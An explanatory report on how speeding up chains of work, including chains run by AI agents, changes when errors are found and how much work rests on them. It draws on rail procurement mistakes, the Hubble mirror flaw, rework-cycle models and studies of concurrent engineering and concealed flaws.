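# How the speed of automated work affects when errors are found and how far they spread

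## What changes when a chain of work runs faster?

Most large pieces of work are chains of stages, each using what an earlier one produced. Someone specifies what a thing should be, someone else designs it, and other people build it, test it and put it to use. The earlier stages are upstream and the later ones downstream. A mistake made upstream passes downstream until somebody notices it. For example, the designer takes a wrong figure from the specification, and the builder then takes it from the designer's drawing.

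Machines have long sped up single stages of such chains. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can speed up several stages at once and pass results between them in minutes. A faster chain sooner reaches the point where a mistake shows, so people may learn of it earlier. But it also completes more work per hour, so by then far more work may already depend on the same mistake.

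### One wrong figure

In 2019 Renfe, Spain's state rail operator, invited bids for 31 trains for the narrow-gauge lines of Asturias and Cantabria, in the north. The specification set the greatest height and width a train could have. As Bustos (2026) explains in *CAF hands over first 413-series metre-gauge train to Renfe*, Renfe used the limits for newly built tunnels, but the tunnels on these lines are narrow and about a century old, so trains of the specified size would not have fitted.

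For the designers this was an input error, a mistake in what a stage receives, whether a goal, a specification, a figure or an assumption. An execution error is a mistake in carrying out a stage whose inputs were right, such as cutting a panel too short from a correct drawing. The same mistake can be an execution error at one stage and an input error at later ones. Spain's Court of Audit found that Renfe could have looked up the correct clearances in its own databases, so Renfe's staff made an execution error, which became an input error for everyone downstream.

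None of the companies that bid for the contract spotted the problem. According to Europa Press' *El contrato de los trenes de Asturias y Cantabria*, which draws on the Court's report, the train builder CAF won the contract in June 2020 and signed it that December. In February 2021 Renfe learned from Adif, the state company that manages the tracks, that the clearances were impossible. DW's *Spain train chief quits over order of too wide trains* (2023) dates CAF's own discovery to March. The detection lag, which is the time between making an error and discovering it, was more than a year. There was little exposed work, which is the work people do on the basis of an error before anyone finds it. Spain's Ministry of Transport (2023) said that the problem surfaced in the initial design phase, before CAF had built any trains.

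It could have gone much further. Without Adif's information, CAF might have finished the drawings, set up its factory and built the first trains, then discovered the error when testing one of them near a tunnel. Until then, all of this work would have counted as progress. Undiscovered rework is work that counts as finished but contains errors nobody has found yet. Once somebody finds the error, it becomes rework, which is work that people must do again because it, or something it relied on, was wrong.

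A similar mistake in France did get further. SNCF, the French operator, got the platform measurements for its new regional trains from RFF, the company responsible for the tracks. According to Railnews' *Separation of track and train blamed for costly error* (2014), RFF had apparently measured only platforms built since the 1980s, while most French stations are older and have less room. The manufacturer, Alstom, showed the first train to the public in summer 2013, and the press learned of the mismatch the following May. An RFF spokesman admitted that the company had "discovered the problem a bit late".

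By then the trains existed, so the two companies changed the stations. Rail UK's *France's next-generation regional trains too wide for platforms* reports that 1,300 platforms had to be modified at a cost of €50 million, and that about 300 were already done on routes where the new trains had arrived. The width was deliberate. In a joint statement quoted in RTÉ's *New French trains "too wide" for stations*, SNCF and RFF presented the wider trains as a response to public needs.

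### Three measures of "late"

People who say an error was found late may mean that a long time had passed, that a lot of work rested on it, or that it had got through several stages. These measures can differ widely. With the Spanish trains, the error was found more than a year after the tender, but little work rested on it because CAF was only starting on the design. It had got through just one handover, from the specification to the designers.

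Most of the Spanish delay came after the discovery. The ministry conceded that it had taken unacceptably long to settle on a remedy, which was to take the dimensions from a train already running on the network. CAF started manufacturing in February 2024, and the first train reached its depot in Asturias in December 2026. The original contract had set delivery for mid-2024.

The error still cost money even though it was found early. The Court put the increase in the contract price at €19.35 million, about 12%. Only €4.2 million of that was for re-engineering, the item closest to rework, while more than €13.8 million was for supplying the same 31 trains. La Nueva España's *Demoledor informe del Tribunal de Cuenta sobre el "Fevemocho"* (2026) reports that the ministry said in 2023 that the contract had caused no public spending, and that the Court found this untrue.

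Suppose a team of AI agents turns a specification into a design, the design into code and the code into a released product within one afternoon, and a user reports the wrong figure that evening. The error is found far sooner than the Spanish one was, but still only after every stage is finished.

The amount of work exposed to an error can also be large after one stage or small after several. A clerk who copies one wrong figure into 5,000 records has a lot of work to correct without having left the first stage, while an engineer who takes a single rough prototype through design, building and testing has passed every stage and has little to throw away.

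The measure that matters depends on the damage. Passengers waiting for a train care about the number of months, while whoever pays for the rework cares about the amount of work. The number of stages matters because each stage tends to add something that is hard to undo, such as a signed contract, a factory set up for one design or a delivered fleet.

### The basic relation

The link between speed and damage is a multiplication:

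exposed work = speed × detection lag

Speed here is the number of units of work per day, where a unit can be a drawing, a page of code or a machined part. The formula assumes that the pace is steady and that all work after the error relies on it. If only a third of that work does, the exposed work is a third as large.

Doubling the speed would double the exposed work if the lag before discovery stayed the same. Whether the lag changes depends on what triggers the discovery. Some checks follow the calendar, such as a weekly review that happens every Friday however much the team has produced. Others follow the work, such as a test that runs as soon as the work reaches a certain point. Both are checkpoints, where a person or a program examines the work before it continues or while it continues.

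In this example, a chain that produces 10 units a day is sped up to 1,000 a day and runs around the clock. An error enters at the start. The table gives the detection lag and the exposed work for three kinds of checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | At 10 units a day | At 1,000 units a day |
|---|---|---|
| Review after 5 days | 5 days, 50 units | 5 days, 5,000 units |
| Test after 20 units, instant result | 2 days, 20 units | about 29 minutes, 20 units |
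| Test after 20 units, someone reads the result a day later | 3 days, 30 units | just over 1 day, 1,020 units |

With the calendar review, the hundredfold speed-up exposes a hundred times as much work, and the error is found no sooner. With the instant test, the speed-up only helps, because the same 20 units are exposed and people learn of the error within half an hour. In the third row, people learn of the error almost two days sooner than in the slow chain, but by then 34 times as much work has been built on it.

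That third row is probably the commonest case in practice, because most detection mixes the two kinds. A customer's complaint is an example. The product has to reach the customer, which happens sooner in a faster chain, and then the customer has to run into the fault and write in, which takes as long as it ever did. If a test runs after *n* units, its result takes a fixed time *d* to reach someone who acts on it, and the chain produces *v* units a day, then:

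detection lag = *n*/*v* + *d*

exposed work = *n* + *v* × *d*

As *v* grows, the lag shrinks towards *d* but never falls below it, while the exposed work grows without limit. If a chain runs a hundred times faster, the exposed work falls only when the lag drops to less than a hundredth of its previous length.

The same arithmetic gives the number of stages an error has passed through. If each stage in the example takes 500 units, an error followed by 30 units is still in the first stage, and one followed by 1,020 units has reached the third. This assumes that nothing stops the work between stages. A gate is a checkpoint that holds the work back until it passes. With a gate after the first stage and a reviewer who comes every fifth day, the fast chain can expose at most 500 units. However, it finishes those units in half a day and then waits four and a half days, so it averages 100 units a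 day instead of 1,000. Teams that want to avoid this wait let later stages start before the earlier ones are finished and checked. The degree to which they do this is called the concurrency of the work, and higher concurrency puts more work at risk.

Chip factories call their exposed work "wafers at risk", meaning the wafers a machine has processed since the last batch that inspectors measured. A wafer is the silicon disc that carries the chips. In *Impact of Control Plan Design on Tool Risk Management*, Rodriguez Verjan, Pinaton and Dauzère-Pérès (2011) note that the number of wafers at risk depends on how fast the machine runs and how long the measurement takes to come back, which is the relation described above. They simulated different inspection plans with data from an STMicroelectronics factory in Rousset, France, covering about 5,500 batches and more than 100 machines.

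Adding inspections did not always help. The researchers scored each plan by the worst exposure on each machine, averaged over the factory, with existing practice set at 100. With unlimited measuring equipment, a plan that added 50 inspection points cut the score from 57.7 to 42.0. With the least equipment they tried, the same plan raised the score from 140.3 to 197.5. Their explanation is that extra inspections add to the load on the measuring machines, so batches can wait longer for a result. In the terms used above, *n* went down but *d* went up.

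That simulation ran short of review capacity, which is the amount of work the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Its reviewers were machines. Human reviewers also have limits, which are harder to raise by buying equipment.

### Why wrong inputs are harder to catch

So far we have assumed that the checkpoint catches the error whenever it runs. That is fair for many execution errors. If a panel is shorter than the drawing specifies, anyone with the drawing and a ruler can find the mistake. With an input error, the drawing itself is wrong and the panel matches it, so every later stage can do its job correctly and still produce something wrong.

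The mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope is a well-documented case. Perkin-Elmer shaped it by repeatedly measuring the glass and polishing the places that departed from the intended shape. Each measurement used light reflected from the glass and an optical device that served as the template. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) found that one of the device's lenses was 1.3 mm out of place. Most likely, an operator setting the distance with a beam of light used the reflection from a cap on the measuring rod instead of the one from the rod's end. The investigators reproduced this error in the laboratory.

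Polishing to match the template then gave the mirror the wrong shape, with an error ten times the permitted one. A check ran on every polishing cycle, but it could not find this error because the error was in the check itself. Faster polishing would have produced the same faulty mirror sooner. Perkin-Elmer finished polishing in April 1981, the telescope went into orbit in April 1990, and NASA announced the flaw that June, when the images would not come into focus.

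Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the work meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification was right. A Spanish train built exactly to Renfe's clearances would have passed verification but been too big for the narrow tunnels. Validation needs information from outside the chain, such as Adif's knowledge of its tunnels, measurements from a second instrument or observations of a star.

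Perkin-Elmer had evidence of the fault. A separate device, designed to imitate a perfect mirror, showed the fault in the template in February 1981, two months before the polishing ended. Another instrument showed the fault in the mirror itself that May. The staff blamed both readings on flaws in the instruments, which they believed were less accurate than the template. The investigators also noted that worry about cost and schedule discouraged independent tests. The detection lag was therefore nine years, although the evidence was there within months. A faster test would not have shortened the lag, because the staff did not believe the readings they already had.

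People discover an input error when the work conflicts with an independent fact and somebody accepts what the conflict means. Some conflicts appear at a stage of the work itself, such as the first run through a real tunnel, and a faster chain reaches that stage sooner. Others appear only when another office replies, a customer loses patience, or an expert has a free afternoon, and speeding up the chain doesn't make these happen sooner. How a speed-up changes the damage from a wrong input therefore depends on which kinds of detection speed up with the work and which don't, and this is an empirical question.

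## When do ordinary projects discover their early errors?

Large engineering projects offer some of the best evidence on this, and much of it comes from Kenneth Cooper, an American consultant who built computer simulations of them. He built the first for a ship design project at Litton, a defence contractor. Cooper explains in *The rework cycle* (1993), a series of three articles, that standard planning methods could not account for much of the effort on such projects because they treat every task as waiting, in progress or done, and don't allow for tasks that are repeated. He and his colleagues later analysed more than 60 projects, including power plants, aircraft, software and the Channel Tunnel. Rework could make up most of the work on the complex ones.

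### The rework cycle

In Cooper's model, every task starts in a pool of work to be done. The pool empties at a rate that depends on the number of people and their productivity. What they produce is either "work really done", which will never need redoing, or "undiscovered rework".

Cooper calls the share of work that is sound the "quality" of the work, and compares it to a valve that separates sound work from the rest. He treats quality separately from productivity because a team can produce many drawings, few of which are sound.

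When a later stage or a test exposes a flaw, the task moves into a pool of known rework. If the second attempt also goes wrong, the task repeats the cycle.

Take a project of 100 tasks with a quality of 0.7. After the first pass, 70 tasks are sound and 30 are flawed. If nobody has found an error yet, the project reports that it is 100% complete. People later redo the 30 and get 21 right, then redo the other 9, and so on:

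total work = 100 + 30 + 9 + 2.7 + … = 100 / 0.7 ≈ 143 tasks

In general, the total is the original scope divided by the quality. This assumes that redoing a task takes as much effort as doing it the first time, and that a flawed task doesn't spoil any others. Late fixes often take more effort, so 143 is probably too low.

### Cooper's benchmarks

Cooper estimated quality by counting revisions. If engineers issued 500 revised drawings and later had to revise 350 of them again, the quality of that round was 0.3. He adjusted the figures for the effort each round took. The method is practical because most engineering firms already number their revisions, but it is crude because it doesn't distinguish between designers' slips, wrong figures in the specification, and customers changing their minds.

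Across dozens of projects, quality ranged from less than 0.1 to about 0.9. Cooper gives the number of full rounds of rework for each industry, and the last column of the table converts these into quality.

| Type of project | Rounds of rework | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | from very little to 1.5 | about 0.9 to 0.4 |
| Design of large construction projects | about 0.5 to 2.5 | about 0.67 to 0.29 |
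| Electronic systems | 1 to 9 | 0.5 to 0.1 |
| Military aerospace | typically 4 or more | 0.2 or less |

Projects in these industries were not equally hard. Many of the software projects adapted an existing product, while the aerospace ones usually involved a lot of research. But there is still a gap within software. *Dynamic Software Life Cycle Model* (Neimeier, 1994) reports Cooper's average quality as 68% for commercial projects and 34% for defence projects. At those rates, a commercial team does about one and a half times the original scope and a defence team nearly three times. The sample was small, with 21 projects from six companies according to *Project Dynamics*, an MIT lecture (Lyneis, 2012).

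Cooper's other benchmark is the discovery time, which is close to what the previous section called detection lag. He plotted each round of revisions over time and measured the gap between one curve and the next. The gap was typically between a quarter and three-quarters of the scheduled length of the design work, or 6 to 18 months for a design planned to take two years. It includes the time engineers needed to make the correction, so the detection lag was probably somewhat shorter.

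If the designers work at a steady pace, they will have done between a quarter and three-quarters of the original design by the time they discover an error from the first day.

### Reported and real progress

Cooper defined real progress as the hours spent so far divided by the total hours the project takes. Nobody can calculate this until the project is over, so managers report the share of tasks that look finished. An honest manager might report 90% when real progress is 75% or 80%, and keep reporting 90% for months.

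The gap can be much larger. One of Cooper's clients had 1,000 people developing a new system, and the project seemed to be between two-thirds and three-quarters complete. After another year and another thousand staff-years of work, it seemed to have made no progress, or even to have gone backwards. The client called this the "lost year" and asked Cooper what had happened.

According to his diagnosis, the project had really gone from about 30% complete to about 60%, while the reported figure was around 70% at both times. The staff had done a lot of sound work during the year, but they had also found errors in work already reported as done, and the two cancelled out in the reports. The earlier period of apparently rapid progress had been misleading, and the staff learned the project's real state during the year that looked like a failure.

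Software teams tend to discover their errors late for a similar reason. Neimeier cites Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, who modelled software projects in detail, as observing that managers generally don't know a project's real progress until it is about 80% complete. At that point the team tests the modules, puts them together, and can finally count the errors.

Some projects still measure progress by volume. In 2024 GAO, the US Congress's auditor, criticised the Navy for judging whether a new frigate's design was stable largely by how many design documents were complete, rather than by how good they were. More than a year after construction began, the ship's 3D design was still incomplete, and the forecast delivery of the first ship had slipped by 36 months.

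### Do less troubled projects look the same?

Companies rarely hire consultants for projects that are going smoothly. Cooper acknowledged this in an endnote and thought a fairer sample would include more projects with high quality. He also designed the model, chose the measurements and sold the service, so an independent test would be useful.

In *Inter-phase Feedbacks in Construction Projects*, Parvan, Rahmandad and Haghani studied 30 educational building projects from the archive of an American public university, with budgets between $0.5 million and $60 million. They fitted a version of the rework cycle model to 15 randomly chosen projects and used it to forecast the time and cost of the other 15.

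The work was better than in Cooper's sample of large construction projects. On average 21% of the design work was flawed, a quality of 0.79, compared with 0.67 at best in Cooper's projects. The building work had an error rate of only 7%. However, the design errors took longer to find. Until construction began to expose them, their average discovery time was 1.32 times the planned length of the design phase, or more than 14 months for an 11-month design. One likely reason is that the university completed each design and invited bids before any building started, so errors that only a builder would notice were found late.

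The researchers searched for the error rates and delays that best reproduced the projects' planned and actual dates and cost growth, and did not time individual errors. This method may confuse many errors that surface quickly with a few that surface slowly, and the estimated error rates and delays did tend to move in opposite directions across the 15 projects, so the 1.32 is a rough figure.

Every actual result for the other 15 buildings fell within the range of simulated outcomes, and the results were distributed within those ranges about as the model predicted. The distribution is the stronger test because the ranges were wide. A simple forecast based on the university's usual overruns might have done as well, so this supports the rework cycle without proving that it is the right explanation. These designers made fewer errors than Cooper's, but their errors took longer to find, which suggests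 that good work doesn't guarantee early discovery.

### The same project at ten times the speed

All of these projects ran at human speed. We can see what a faster chain might change by returning to the 100 tasks, still with a quality of 0.7, and assuming that every error surfaces exactly five months after somebody makes it. One team completes 10 tasks a month and another completes 100. Both finish the new tasks first, then redo the flawed ones as they learn of them.

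This comparison is this report's extension of Cooper's results, and it holds only if the five-month delay does not shrink when the work speeds up.

| | 10 tasks a month | 100 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks done once | after 10 months | after 1 month |
| First error surfaces | after 5 months | after 5 months |
| Tasks done by then | 50 | 100 |
| Flaws known at the end of the first pass | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
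| Reported completion at that point | 85% | 100% |
| Sound tasks at that point | 70 | 70 |
| Less than one flawed task left | after about 24 months | after about 16 months |

The slow team learns of its first error halfway through, when it can still do the remaining 50 tasks differently. The fast team completes its last task four months before its first error surfaces. During that time, its reports show a complete project with no known faults, so other people have good reason to start using the result.

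In the last row, working ten times as fast shortens the time to a sound result by only a third, because each round of errors still takes five months to appear. If the slow team kept its pace but found its errors in two and a half months instead of five, it would reach a sound result in about 18 months, almost as soon as the fast team.

We can't tell from Cooper's figures whether the delay would stay at five months if the same project ran ten times faster, because he compared different projects, all of which people carried out at an ordinary pace. He expressed discovery time as a share of the schedule. If that share stayed the same, the delay would shrink from five months, which is half of a ten-month schedule, to about two weeks, which is half of a one-month schedule. The fast team would then also have done 50 tasks when its first error surfaced, and the speed-up would have done no harm.

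The time it takes to discover an error probably shrinks somewhat over a project, because later work exposes earlier errors. Parvan and colleagues found that design errors surfaced faster as construction advanced, and in their fitted model the discovery time at the end of construction was 44% of its initial value. Lyneis gives his students a model based on the same idea. In it, design work can reveal at most 60% of the design errors, a value chosen for the exercise rather than measured, and the rest surface only when people build and test the product.

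A faster project reaches those stages sooner, but the delay in finding errors may not shrink in proportion to the work time. In an example from the manual for Vensim, a simulation program, the average time to detect an error falls from five months at the start of a project to three months at the halfway point and half a month at the end, when people notice, for example, that the ventilation shafts are the wrong size for the equipment. With these numbers in place of the fixed five months, the slow team would finish the first pass with about 3 of its 30 original errors still hidden, and the fast team with about 22. The fast team takes only weeks to reach the stage where errors are noticed quickly, but it finishes the last task soon after.

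The example also keeps quality at 0.7, which may be too high. Cooper (1994) argues in *The $2,000 hour* that when managers try to catch up through overtime, pressure and rapid hiring, work quality falls and rework grows. If the faster team's quality dropped to 0.6, its total work would rise from 143 tasks to 167. Machines don't get tired, so this evidence about people may not apply to them, but it is a reason to measure quality after a speed-up rather than assume it hasn't changed.

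### When faster discovery helps most

Cooper also used his model to see how much time a project would save by finding its errors sooner. He tried discovery times of a quarter, a half, three-quarters and the whole of the planned schedule, each at different levels of quality. Faster discovery shortened the project at most levels of quality, and shortened it most when quality was middling.

Projects with very high quality have few errors to discover. At 0.95, only 5 tasks in 100 are flawed, and after one round of corrections almost no flawed tasks remain. When quality is very low, people find errors sooner but redo the work under the same bad conditions. At 0.1, a team that finds and redoes all 90 flawed tasks will get 81 of them wrong again. Cooper therefore advised such teams to improve the quality of their work first, then speed up discovery with earlier reviews and tests.

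The advice for low-quality teams probably depends on how scarce labour is. At a quality of 0.1, the 100 tasks take as much effort as 1,000, and people who already have a long list of tasks to redo gain little from adding to it sooner. A chain of machines that can redo 90 tasks in an afternoon could gain a lot from finding errors quickly, even when most of its attempts fail, provided that the checks are good enough to identify the failures.

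One of Cooper's clients was in the range where finding errors sooner helps. It wanted to announce a launch date for a new product, but had a history of missing its launch dates. Its work was fairly good, but its procedures encouraged teams to make their parts as complete as possible before anyone tested the assembled prototype, so errors turned up near the end, just as the company was making its announcements. On Cooper's advice it started testing much earlier. Testing cost more, and the managers found it a bit "scary" to see the errors so early, but he reports that the total time and cost fell significantly and the launch dates became much more dependable.

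## What happens to discovery when stages are overlapped or compressed?

A company can try to finish a project sooner by overlapping its stages, so that designers begin while their colleagues are still writing the specification, or by compressing them, so that each round of designing, building and testing gets less time. Manufacturers widely adopted overlapping in the 1980s and 1990s under the name of concurrent engineering. Both methods affect when errors are found, because people start work on information that nobody has finished checking.

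In *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (2003), Ford and Sterman examine a common failure of overlapped projects. A project with the "90% syndrome" gets about 90% of the way on schedule, then stalls and takes roughly twice as long as planned. At one company they worked with, products took 225% of the projected time on average, with a standard deviation of 85%.

Their main case is a chip that a large American semiconductor firm developed under the code name Python. The firm planned to finish in 39 weeks and took 69. The project kept close to its schedule until week 20 and was 73% complete at the original deadline. Progress then halved, from 1.8% a week to 0.9%, so the remaining 27% took another 30 weeks. The staff were well trained in concurrent development, but the plan assumed that no work would have to return to an earlier phase.

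### How the model works

Ford and Sterman extended the rework cycle from a single pool of tasks to a network of phases, such as product definition, design and prototype testing. Each phase checks its own work before passing it on, and the checks miss some flaws. Ford and Sterman (1997), in *Dynamic Modeling of Product Development Processes*, give the equations, which in words are:

flawed tasks found = tasks checked × share flawed × chance of spotting a flaw

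tasks approved = tasks checked − flawed tasks found

Suppose checkers review 100 tasks in one phase, 30 of the tasks are flawed, and the checkers catch 60% of the flawed ones. They reject 18 tasks and approve the other 82, including 12 flawed ones, so about 15% of the approved work is wrong.

The team in each phase releases its approved tasks in packages. Chip designers have to release nearly everything at once, because the next team needs almost all of the code before it can prepare a prototype. If a later team notices a flaw, it meets with the original team to agree on what is wrong. The original team then corrects the task, checks it and releases it again, and the teams in between redo whatever they built on it. If no team notices the flaw, it reaches the customer.

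The model also needs an estimate of how much of a phase's work can be done at each point. In a ten-storey building, the steelworkers can start with only the first floor, and each floor they finish makes the next one available. For Python, the researchers asked four people how much of the design the designers could do once a given share of the product definition was ready. The marketing representative and the product architect, who supplied the definition, thought the designers could start when few specifications had been released. The design manager and the designer thought the designers needed most of them first. This disagreement had already caused conflict and delay on earlier projects.

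Ford and Sterman set up their model using estimates from the project's staff and from earlier research. The simulated project stalled much as the real one had, even though they gave it ample staff. They attributed the remaining differences to staffing problems that the model leaves out. This is a weaker test than the one Parvan and colleagues ran on university buildings, because it compares the model with the same project used to set it up. The percentages that follow are better read as an illustration of how overlap works than as a forecast for other projects.

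### More overlap, less rework and more errors

Ford and Sterman then changed the amount of overlap. In their terms, 50% more concurrency means a phase can do 75% of its work at the point where it could previously do 50%.

This increase cut the project's duration by 22%. A further increase of the same size cut it by another 6%, and increases beyond that saved almost no more time. Total work, including rework, fell from 1.55 times the project's scope to 1.27 times. But the errors still in the product at completion rose from 5% of the scope to 6.7%.

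Ford and Sterman found that total work fell even though each error took more effort to correct, because later phases that start early do more work on top of it. A different effect outweighed that extra effort. With little overlap, a designer who has the full specification may notice a contradiction before designing anything, and the correction involves only two neighbouring phases. With a lot of overlap, several phases have done much of their work before anyone can notice the flaw. It then surfaces in a distant phase such as prototype testing, and the correction has to go back through design, layout and fabrication before anyone can test it again. Because these loops are so long, a project probably gets through fewer rounds of correction before it ends.

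For a project of 1,000 tasks, the extra overlap shortens the schedule and saves 280 tasks of work, but it delivers 67 errors to the customer instead of 50. A manager who tracked only the schedule and the budget would miss the added errors. Leaving aside the value of finishing earlier, the extra overlap is a bad bargain if an error that reaches the customer costs more than about 16 tasks of work. An error in a chip already in production could easily cost more than that.

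Ford and Sterman assume that the final test phase finds every error it can, but that it can't find some of the mistakes people made when defining the product. The remaining errors therefore seem to be mostly input errors, where the chip does what its specification says but the customer wanted something else, such as lower power consumption.

### How much of this the researchers assumed

Ford and Sterman assume that the chance of spotting a flaw falls as overlap increases, so their finding that more errors get through follows partly from that assumption. They base the assumption on interviews and give no measurements of how many flaws people caught at different degrees of overlap.

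The interviews suggest two separate causes, incomplete information and lack of time. A programme manager at a large manufacturer said that teams often put parts from an early prototype into a later one, so the tests did not cover the current design. An engineer at the same company said that when time was short, the team would still carry out its failure analyses (methodical searches for ways a part could go wrong), but less thoroughly.

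Both causes are plausible enough to include in a model. But the rise from 5% to 6.7% mostly shows what would follow if the engineers were right about their checks. The shrinking time savings depend less directly on this assumption, since a phase can't finish before it has received what it needs.

### Errors that people keep to themselves

The simulation also assumes that staff in the early phases concealed half of the flaws they found. Ford and Sterman explain in a companion paper that they made this assumption to match Python's history.

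Ford and Sterman's *The Liar's Club* takes its title from the name people at a major defence contractor used for the weekly meeting of project team leaders. Everyone at the meeting was hiding that their own part was late, and each hoped somebody else would have to admit it first. The schedule would then slip for everyone, and the others could catch up without taking the blame.

People also kept quiet about problems for other reasons. Engineers at an electronics company delayed reporting them because each report created a lot of paperwork. At a car maker, the custom was not to mention a problem until you had a solution.

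Ford and Sterman compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, whatever they do, but all are worse off if everyone betrays than if everyone stays loyal. If all the teams keep quiet, the deadline stands and nobody is in trouble yet. A team that exposes another's flaws gains time when the schedule slips, but its colleagues take the blame and may retaliate. If everyone speaks up, management is angry with everyone. Players usually find it easier to cooperate when they expect to meet again, and these engineers work together daily and on successive projects. But cooperation here means keeping quiet together, which is bad for the company.

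In the model, a concealed flaw simply goes forward as approved work. Nobody makes any additional mistakes. The table combines results from both papers.

| Known flaws that staff conceal | Total work, relative to scope | Errors left at completion | Errors left with 50% more overlap | Time saved by the extra overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | about 1% | 1.4% | almost 30 weeks |
| Half (the assumption for Python) | 1.55 | 5% | 6.7% | about 15 weeks |
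| All | 2.00 | 6.8% | 9.8% | 11 weeks |

With full concealment, the project finished 15 weeks later than with full honesty, though it appeared to be going faster for most of the original 39 weeks. Reported progress later fell for ten weeks as testers found flaws that people in the other phases had hidden, much as it did in the "lost year" of Cooper's client. Even if an engineer finds a flaw within a day, hiding it leaves work exposed to it, because the people who could stop the work don't hear about it.

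The table shows that when nobody hides anything, the extra overlap saves the most time and adds only 0.4 percentage points of errors. So the harm in the original simulation comes largely from overlap and concealment acting together. Nobody counted the hidden flaws at Python, so the figure of half is an estimate. Ford and Sterman thought from their fieldwork that the true share was often higher.

They suggest rewarding people who report problems early, and they see promise in tools that make problems visible to everyone. When Boeing designed the 777, its drafting software showed where two systems needed the same space in the aircraft, so people could find a clash without anyone having to admit to it.

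### Test results for a design that has already changed

Even honest staff with good tests can correct the wrong thing if the rounds of testing come too close together. *Phantom Work* (McCarthy, 2008), a doctoral thesis based on fieldwork at an American vehicle maker, illustrates this with a motorcycle.

At a test assembly, the headlamp doesn't fit the bracket on the frame, and the engineers responsible for the two parts agree that both need to change. The headlamp engineer can design and make a new headlamp within days. The frame takes a month or more to make, and testing it properly takes thousands of miles on the road. Everyone is expected to bring a part to the next assembly, which comes before the new frame is ready, so the frame engineer sends a half-finished redesign.

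The new headlamp doesn't fit the half-changed frame either. Because both parts have changed, the engineers treat this as a new fault and agree on new changes, perhaps to a headlamp that was already right. McCarthy calls this a phantom error, because it would not have existed if the parts had been assembled after the frame changes were finished.

More work is lost on the frame itself. Its engineer kept fixing the original fault after sending off the half-finished version, so the frame has already changed by the time the results of the second assembly arrive. The engineers will probably act on the new results anyway and discard the changes made in the meantime.

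McCarthy simulated a project with two linked components of 1,000 parts each, three test assemblies and a launch in month 36. When both teams worked at the same speed, there was no phantom work, and 1,616 of the 2,000 designs were sound at launch. That number fell to 1,437 when one team was twice as fast as the other, and to 1,310 when it was three times as fast. The average speed was the same each time, so the drop was due to the difference in speed between the teams.

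Phantom work is absent at equal speeds almost by definition, since both parts are then ready or unready together. The fall in sound designs is more informative, but phantom work may not explain all of it, because McCarthy assumes that designers make more mistakes when they rush to meet an assembly date, and the slower team had to rush more.

Another of the thesis's findings, that extra test assemblies can leave more errors, depends on the same assumption. The vehicle maker had been adding assemblies to find faults sooner. In the simulation, each assembly created another deadline, and the designers cut corners to meet it. A project with a single prototype assembly, in month 13, had the fewest errors at launch, a project with four had the most, and a project with no prototype was in between. When McCarthy varied the date of the single assembly, holding it in month 19 left fewer errors than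 month 6 or month 13.

McCarthy also reran a troubled project from the company's past with only three assemblies. This gave 1,415 sound designs instead of 1,393, which is hardly a difference, but it took about 9% less design work.

This is compatible with Cooper, whose client did well by testing its prototype much earlier, because that client had been leaving its tests until near the end. McCarthy's company already tested often and had too little time to act on the results. Its assemblies were also slow and expensive, and some required it to stop normal production. McCarthy accepts that frequent virtual assemblies might help, and notes that software developers combine their work daily. The case against frequent testing is therefore weak where tests are quick and inexpensive. Phantom errors could still occur in such tests, because they depend on whether the parts being tested belong to the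 same round of changes.

### When overlap is safe

Overlapping stages is sometimes worthwhile, and McCarthy summarises a rule from Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997) for deciding when. The decision depends on how quickly the upstream information settles and how sensitive the downstream work is to changes in it. The downstream stage can start early if the information settles early and later changes are easy to absorb, but it should wait if the information keeps changing until the end and each change ruins a lot of work. The three researchers assume that information flows only one way, so their model doesn't cover pairs like the headlamp and the frame, where each part can force a change in the other.

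In *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering*, Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer (2002) studied how engineers make this choice in practice. Terwiesch spent four months at a German luxury carmaker, following ten decisions about the climate control system of a new model. The researchers interviewed about 40 engineers and managers, most of them several times.

Information is precise if it is specific, and stable if it is unlikely to change. A traveller flying from Philadelphia to Paris can tell a taxi driver to come at 14:34, which is precise but will probably change, or between noon and six, which will probably hold but isn't much use to the driver. The traveller can't give a time that is both precise and stable until the plane lands. Engineers face the same choice, and the best option depends on how much a change would disrupt the people downstream.

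| Unsettled information | Cost of a late change | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| How much warm water the engine would supply | Little if the flow changed by less than 5%, a lot if it changed by more | Treated the first figure as a range and sketched a fallback |
| Whether the car would have a device for storing heat | A possible delay to the launch | Planned the engine compartment both ways |
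| Settings for the control software | Almost nothing | Used exact settings and changed them after tests |
| The shape of the engine next to the air intake | €190,000 for one change made after work on the production tools had begun | Worked from the engine's outline, then made change after change |

The software was cheap to change because the company stored its settings on a rewritable chip, which added about €3 to the cost of each car. The engineers could therefore start early on settings they knew were provisional and correct them even after the car had been sold.

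For the air intake, the company's records showed 18 changes to three components, and their cost rose steeply from one phase to the next. The project manager's rule of thumb was that the cost of a given change rose tenfold once the company had started on the prototype tools, and tenfold again once it had started on the production tools.

The two parts of the rule fit into a single comparison. Overlap pays when:

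value of the time saved > expected number of changes × cost of adjusting to each one

The number of changes depends on how quickly the information settles, and the cost of each change depends on how sensitive the downstream work is. Suppose starting a month early is worth €50,000 and the engineers expect two changes. They should start early if each change costs €10,000, but wait if the same changes come one phase later and cost €100,000 each.

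The hard part is estimating the number of changes. The air-intake engineers thought only the engine's shape mattered, but other factors kept turning up that they had not known to ask about. Terwiesch and colleagues conclude that when people can't even list what might change, it may be better not to overlap stages at all.

For input errors, a worse problem is that the rule deals only with information that people know to be provisional. If everyone believed a wrong figure was final, work would go ahead under the rule. Renfe's train dimensions were part of a formal tender, so bidders had no reason to treat them as a rough guess. Waiting for upstream work to finish protects a project from changes that are already on their way, but it doesn't help with an error that nobody is looking for.

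### What carries over to automated work

None of these researchers studied AI, and some of the causes they describe are clearly human. The findings about rushed designers, like Cooper's evidence on overtime, may not apply to AI agents, and an agent has no career to protect by hiding flaws. If no one hid flaws, the top row of the table would be the closest guide, and overlap does the most good and the least harm in that row. But people would still set the deadlines and report to their managers, and they could hide a problem that an agent had reported to them.

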